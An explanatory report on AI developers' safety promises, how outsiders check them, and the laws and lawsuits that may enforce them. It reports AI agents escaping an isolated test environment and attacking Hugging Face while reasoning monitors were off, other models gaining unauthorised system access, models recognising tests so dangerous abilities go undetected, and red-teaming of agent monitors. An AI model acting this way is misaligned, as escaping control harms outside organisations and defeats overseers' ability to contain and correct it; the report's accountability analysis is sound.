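# Public safety commitments by AI developers: how they are tested and what protects disclosure

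## What AI developers promise and who checks

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety promises, which may cover the dangerous abilities they test for, the protections they will add if they find them, and the uses they forbid. The promises address risks that would mostly harm people outside the company, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacks on computer networks, or a system its makers can no longer control. Most of these promises began as voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have since turned parts of them into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, protects whistleblowers inside AI companies.

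Most of the evidence of whether an AI developer has kept its safety commitments is in its own test logs, meeting notes and server settings. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, what it lets them inspect, or what its staff tell them.

AI developers make safety promises in three main forms: general statements of principles, joint pledges by several companies to a government, and safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a single developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

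### Principles and joint pledges

AI developers' statements of principles, sometimes called AI ethics or usage policies, describe values and forbidden uses in general terms. They rarely include a test or a date, so readers can check them only where they ban something outright. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their outright bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept narrower limits, which cover domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

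The first major joint pledge dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the US government. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the signatories undertook to:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to a model's capacity to copy itself;
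2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that would let a thief run it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
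7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can easily check some of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws in its AI systems. Others are hard to judge, because nobody defined what would count as failing to "prioritise" research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the companies. They also point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

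The pledge's scope also changed between signings. In July it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. By September it covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it could cover a new model from a company well behind the leaders, which the July wording would have excluded. The companies intended the pledge to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but they didn't say who would decide whether that had happened.

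In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made a more demanding pledge to the British and South Korean governments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) applies to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. If they could not, they would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. Finally, they agreed to assign people and resources to these commitments, report publicly on how they carry them out, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking.

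Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company may revise its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons, and it may withhold information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. In the UK government's announcement of the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a later joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

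Twelve developers now have a published safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed these twelve in December 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found the same twelve in September 2026. (The figure of 12 given by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counts something slightly different, the companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.)

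Four more companies joined the Seoul pledge after the summit, bringing the total to twenty, so eight signatories are missing from the list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, names six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, well over a year after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had never signed the pledge, had none either.

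### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks are based on what researchers call if-then commitments. An invented example would be: *if a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, monitoring that detects and blocks such attacks must be in place before release.* The ability to break into the network is the threshold, the level of capability at which the framework requires a stated action. The monitoring is the safeguard, the measure the framework requires at that level.

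To apply the clause, the developer needs a test, such as a set of mock networks with realistic defences. Its engineers have to try hard to bring out what the model can do, by giving it suitable tools and many attempts, and perhaps by testing a version that does not refuse such requests. Evaluators call this elicitation, and without it a strong model can look weak. If the results fall below the threshold, the developer may release the model and test it again later, since further training or better tools can make it more capable. If the results reach the threshold, engineers build the monitoring and try to get past it themselves. Someone with authority over the release then approves or stops it.

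Frameworks differ in how they follow this pattern. OpenAI's has two levels: models that reach "High" need safeguards before deployment, and models that reach "Critical" need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

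### What a checker has to find out

Anyone checking whether the developer kept the invented clause needs to know whether the model reached the threshold, whether and when the monitoring was in place, and who approved the release.

A threshold is easier to check when it is a number. Until June 2026, xAI committed to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published test of honesty. Zhu documents that xAI then replaced this figure with a general undertaking to determine whether each risk is acceptable. Most developers define their thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, and two honest experts could disagree about a model near that line. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold,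 and added safeguards as a precaution. The same researchers warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected even when the developer tests in good faith.

A safeguard can exist and still not work. The monitoring in the invented clause might cover the public chat application but not the interface that other software companies pay to use, or it might miss attacks that a user splits into innocent-looking steps. Someone has to attack the monitoring to find out whether it works, because reading a description of it isn't enough.

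The checker also needs to know when the developer acted. If the developer switched the monitoring on a week after release, it broke the clause, but someone checking a month later would find the monitoring running. The checker also needs the version of the framework that was in force at the time, which can be hard to identify. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file but kept the version number, 1.1, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the frontier. Zhu traced 306 significant changes to existing commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers and classed 75% of them as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. That share leaves out 173 newly added commitments, and language models did much of the coding, with no second human coder to check Zhu's judgement. Even so, someone who reads only the current text may be holding a developer to a weaker commitment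 than the one it made.

The hardest fact to get is usually who decided to release a model, and it matters because the people who judge the test results may want the release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project). At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

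### The system card

The main public evidence on all four points is the system card (some companies call it a model card), a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. In it, the developer reports on whether it has kept its own promises. In a good card for the invented clause, the developer would describe the mock networks, give the model's success rate, state whether it considers the threshold reached, and explain how the monitoring performed under attack.

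Model cards vary widely in what they cover. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 of them and found that more than 90% included technical categories of information, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Leading developers can do much better, and the review describes the safety sections of OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation as the most extensive among the five leading developers it compared. But longer documentation does not solve the problem identified in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to real use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

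Some of the secrecy is justified. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a full account of the monitoring would help attackers evade it. The pledges allow for this. Under the White House text, for example, companies are to publish dangerous-capability results only to the extent that doing so is responsible. But each company decides what it can responsibly publish, and an outsider cannot tell whether it withheld a result to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment. A card published with a release also comes too late for any risk from the model's earlier use inside the company. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm without being released to the public.

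### Who checks

Researchers who work from public documents can compare all the companies on the same terms, and anyone can repeat their work, but they see only what companies publish. Wang and colleagues scored eleven of sixteen companies at zero on protecting model weights because they found no adequate public evidence of it. A company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would get the same score as a company with no security.

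Outside evaluators with access to a developer's systems can check more than what it publishes. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading a system card. But evaluators depend on the developers they evaluate, because they usually work under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of what they find.

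Journalists have no right to inspect AI companies, but they can question executives, compare the accounts of several insiders and publish documents that a company wants to keep private. Sometimes they learn that the company does not know the answer. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2026 report by Manson and Chang in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

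Employees have the most direct knowledge of what a developer does. An engineer may have seen the test results before anyone summarised them, or know that the monitoring was off on the day of release. But few employees know everything relevant, and the same engineer may not know that another team had put a substitute in place. Employees also have the most to lose by reporting a problem. A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or any other punishment for making the report. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Not every truthful report is protected, and much can depend on what it is about and who receives it. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise has not necessarily broken a law, so a report about the broken promise may not be protected.

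## When a published promise becomes legally binding

A safety promise on a company's website is usually not a contract, because the public gives the company nothing in return. In the United States, the promise can still have legal force if it misleads customers or investors, if a statute requires the developer to follow it, or if the developer made it to a government in exchange for something. The European Union imposes safety duties that apply regardless of what a developer has promised.

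### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5. The FTC usually gets an order requiring a first offender to stop, and it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order.

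Since the late 1990s the FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A safety framework is similar, but it is harder to show that its promises are material. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft letters may never have heard of the developer's tests for help with nerve agents, and might have subscribed without them. A bank that lets the same developer's AI agents into its network can more plausibly say it cared how the developer contains them.

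Courts also refuse to punish what lawyers call puffery, vague self-praise that no reasonable customer would take as a statement of fact. "We put safety first" is a typical example, because nobody could say what evidence would disprove it. "We test every model before release" is a factual claim that a single untested release would disprove, though the company could argue that a brief automated check was a test, or that an updated version was not a new model. "We will test every model" is harder still to enforce, because a sincere promise isn't false when the company makes it. The enforcer would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or left it on the website after abandoning it.

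California's Unfair Competition Law goes further than Section 5. It covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and "fraudulent" requires only that members of the public are likely to be deceived. A plaintiff can prove a practice unlawful by showing that it broke almost any other law. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can get an injunction or their money back, but they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission.

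That ruling may matter in the lawsuit that four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed under this law on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

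In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits quote the AI executives' own warnings and agree with them, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The quotations help to show that the companies knew of the risk, but not that they deceived anyone, and the nonprofits' main complaint is not that the companies hid the danger. The plaintiffs therefore have to persuade the court that developing systems with this risk is itself unlawful or unfair.

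On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a more conventional deception claim against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The word "safe" can be a boast or a factual claim, depending on the company's surrounding statements.

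### Misleading investors

A false safety claim can also break securities law if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, shareholders who sue must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it knew this or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also enforce the rule, without having to prove reliance or loss.

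In shareholder suits, too, courts distinguish vague claims from specific ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the chief executive's misconduct had made the company's ethics code a false statement. The court held that the code described aspirations. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the accident rates the company had given investors as evidence of its safety record were false. A court let the case proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million.

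Rule 10b-5 covers private companies as well, but a stock market listing gives a developer many more shareholders and a daily share price they can use to calculate losses. A company that offers shares to the public must also file a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who buy those shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in that document without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Congress gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering.

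Several leading developers are therefore about to face more legal risk over what they say about safety. Anthropic amended its registration statement on 10 November 2026, and OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. In its filing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves, since shareholders who were told of a risk have a weaker claim that they were misled about it. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on this ground. The company had repeated its general warnings about security failures without disclosing one it had already found. An AI developer would face the same argument if it warned investors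 that it might lose control of a model when it already had.

However, securities law protects investors' money. If a developer skips a promised test and its share price never moves, shareholders have no loss to recover.

### Laws that make a developer follow its own framework

Three newer laws deal with safety frameworks directly.

| Law | Developers covered | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
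| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

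The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models used internally. The Act does not set any threshold or prescribe any safeguard. Whenever the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played, which it can do in the system card.

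Suppose a developer's framework under SB 53 contains the invented clause from the previous section, which requires monitoring before the release of a model that can break into a well-defended network. If the developer releases such a model without the monitoring, it has broken state law. The attorney general would have to prove that the model had reached the threshold and that the monitoring was missing. He would not have to find a customer who was misled or a person who was harmed, as he might under older laws. Evidence would be hard to get because the developer runs the tests. SB 53 helps a little. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

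The Act also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, or about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements made outside the official framework, so a developer that lied about this risk in a blog post or a voluntary policy could break the Act. For both subjects, the developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

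SB 53 covers less than most readers of a safety framework might expect. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Promises about privacy or bias fall outside this definition. A loss of control that injures nobody and does limited damage might also fall outside it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injury can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

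New York's legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely and requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

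The central duties in the EU AI Act apply regardless of what the developer has written. A company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has to prove that the developer intentionally or negligently broke one of these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework, and a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory that breaks the Code has not automatically broken the Act, but the Commission considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

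### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI has additional obligations because it began as a charity. Attorneys general supervise charitable assets for the public, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object when it wanted to turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation. Both agreed in October 2025 in return for 20 commitments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes these as concessions that his office secured after a year-and-a-half investigation. If OpenAI breaks them, it breaks an agreement with the two attorneys general, who do not have to show that the breach misled anyone.

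The most important commitment requires the new corporation's directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a model's release.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, assessed all 20 commitments from public evidence. One co-author of the assessment, Tyler Whitmer, is also a lawyer for the nonprofits that sued in November. The campaign graded five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant and three as "potentially noncompliant". Of the other four, OpenAI had partly met one, two were not yet due, and there was too little public information to judge the last.

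The three doubtful commitments concern whether directors really put the mission first, whether the nonprofit has enough staff and resources, and whether a majority of the corporation's board is independent. The main evidence cited on the first is an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not run on these tests.

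That is good evidence of poor safety practice, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The commitment limits what directors may consider, and a director who considers only the mission can still make a bad decision. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need to know what the directors were told and why they acted as they did. Some evidence also suggests that the oversight works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked to delay two model releases and that nobody had resisted.

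### Enforcement so far

The attack on Hugging Face also led to the first serious attempts by governments to enforce safety promises. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them safely. Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but a company that destroys records after receiving one risks sanctions in any later lawsuit.

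California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. At about the same time, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cited reports that the FTC was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community.

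Part of California's case against OpenAI depends on what the company had promised. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company takes the problem seriously and has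 engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

The deception claim looks stronger than most, because "constant oversight" is close to a statement of fact and OpenAI has admitted that some of its monitoring was off. Much will depend on the exact words OpenAI used and whether they covered tests of this kind. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the size of any penalty would depend on how the court counts violations.

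The public accusations against OpenAI under SB 53 have come from the Midas Project. In February 2026 it alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the Act, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September it made a second allegation, about OpenAI's Astra models, that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project cannot take either claim to court, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act.

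In Europe, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models until August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in their case because they were accidentally run in an environment that was not isolated. To act on such incidents, the Commission might first have to show that the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market.

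None of the investigations and lawsuits had produced a penalty by early December 2026. The laws written for AI are new, the lawsuits are at an early stage, and no court has decided how specific an AI developer's safety promise must be for the developer to be liable for breaking it.

### The incentive to promise less

If the law punishes developers for breaking specific promises but not vague ones, their lawyers have good reason to prefer vague ones. Gallagher argues that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules", and that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

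OpenAI's conduct since the Act took effect supports the objection. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping its older and more detailed Preparedness Framework as a separate document. Not For Private Gain compared the two. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with outsiders on its tests. The newer one omits the commitment to stop development and, on working with outsiders, provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Anthropic also wrote a less detailed document for SB 53 and kept its fuller policy voluntary.

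The policy analyst Dean Ball defends laws that leave the details to developers. Gallagher reports that Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The history of safety frameworks gives his view some support, since xAI dropped its 50% honesty threshold within a year. If a legislature had written that number into law, it might have remained in force much longer, whether or not it was a good measure of danger.

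But Ball argues mainly against lawmakers writing technical tests, which doesn't show that each developer should write its own. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and no public company chooses the rules for its own audit. The EU is closer to this model, because a developer there has to assess and reduce systemic risks even if it has promised nothing. It is also unclear whether SB 53 has made developers promise less overall. Companies were already weakening their voluntary frameworks before it took effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs alongside the thinner versions. The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives those voluntary documents some legal weight. On balance, the objection gives lawmakers a strong reason to add minimum standards to laws like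 SB 53, but little reason to repeal them.

Developers could also try to make stronger promises together, so that none of them loses business by being careful. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's pledge to pause failed because it bound only Anthropic. But US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers can sue over them for three times their losses. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September 2026 suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. A joint promise to delay new models is the most exposed to such a claim, because it directly limits what customers can buy. A shared commitment to audits or internal controls, such as the White House Accord, carries less risk.

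## Scoring companies from public documents

Researchers can check some of a company's safety promises by comparing them with what it has published, without a subpoena or access to its systems. Several groups do this for many companies and publish the results as scorecards.

To make a scorecard, researchers break each promise into small questions, called indicators, that they can answer with a yes or no or a mark on a short scale. They decide what evidence would justify a yes, search the companies' public documents for it, and score every company on every indicator. Some researchers also show the companies their draft scores, so that a company can object or publish more. The overall score is an average in which some indicators may count more than others.

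### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used this method on the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the pledge, with two to seven indicators for each of its eight commitments. They scored each company on every indicator, giving 480 scores.

The scores were based only on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model cards and safety frameworks. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis were excluded, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish. Indicators that concerned a particular model were scored using the company's flagship model.

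The indicator on access to model weights shows how the scorers turned a commitment into a score. The companies had agreed to protect unreleased weights, partly by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To get the point, a company had to describe restricting access to the weights themselves to staff who needed it for their work. Limits on access to code or training data did not count. The scorers found that Anthropic's safety framework described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to weights, so they gave the company a 0. Anthropic got the other two points for weight security, on cybersecurity and on detecting insider threats, so it scored 67% on that commitment. The missing point lowered its overall score by 3.3 percentage points.

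The scorers gave a 0 whenever they found no adequate evidence, whether the company had published nothing or only something too vague. A 0 therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Anthropic, for example, may have restricted access to its weights all along.

The scorers were more generous when a pledge was vague, such as the companies' promise to protect children, which didn't say how. They gave the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers also gave full marks for watermarking to companies that made no image or audio models. Anthropic got four points this way, as many as Apple earned on the whole pledge.

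Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. All four researchers discussed the 117 items on which the two had differed until they agreed, and they published every score with the reason for it.

Wang and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest with 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but none got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

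The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. That figure is uncertain because it is based on zeros for eleven companies, including Palantir, but a table in the study gives Palantir full marks. Full marks for Palantir would raise the average to 23%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership could itself earn a company two points, because members share unpublished information about risks, but this explains only about seven percentage points of the gap. The companies that signed first also tended to score higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was closer to what those companies already did. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

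All these scores describe what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so they don't show which company keeps its promises best now.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader and more recent scorecard. The summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers companies' safety practices in general, including matters on which they have promised nothing. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

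- risk assessment, meaning the tests that companies and outsiders run on current models;
- current harms, including results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including whistleblowing policies;
- information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered evidence from company documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. The experts had a grading scale but no fixed weights, so each decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the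 six domain averages.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A small difference in score can change the grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the usual value of a C+, and the institute printed a C in its results table but a C+ in the text beside it. The companies did worst on existential safety, where six of the nine failed and the best grade was a D+.

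The graders also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its rivals do. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One grader thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These findings are among the most reliable in the index because anyone can compare a framework's old text with the new.

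Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. According to the institute, the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

### Scoring the frameworks and scoring openness

Two other recent scorecards are narrower but more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the text of the twelve published safety frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

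Anthropic scored highest at 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising. The newness of the field does not explain the whole gap, however, because a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its rivals would score 54%. All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework.

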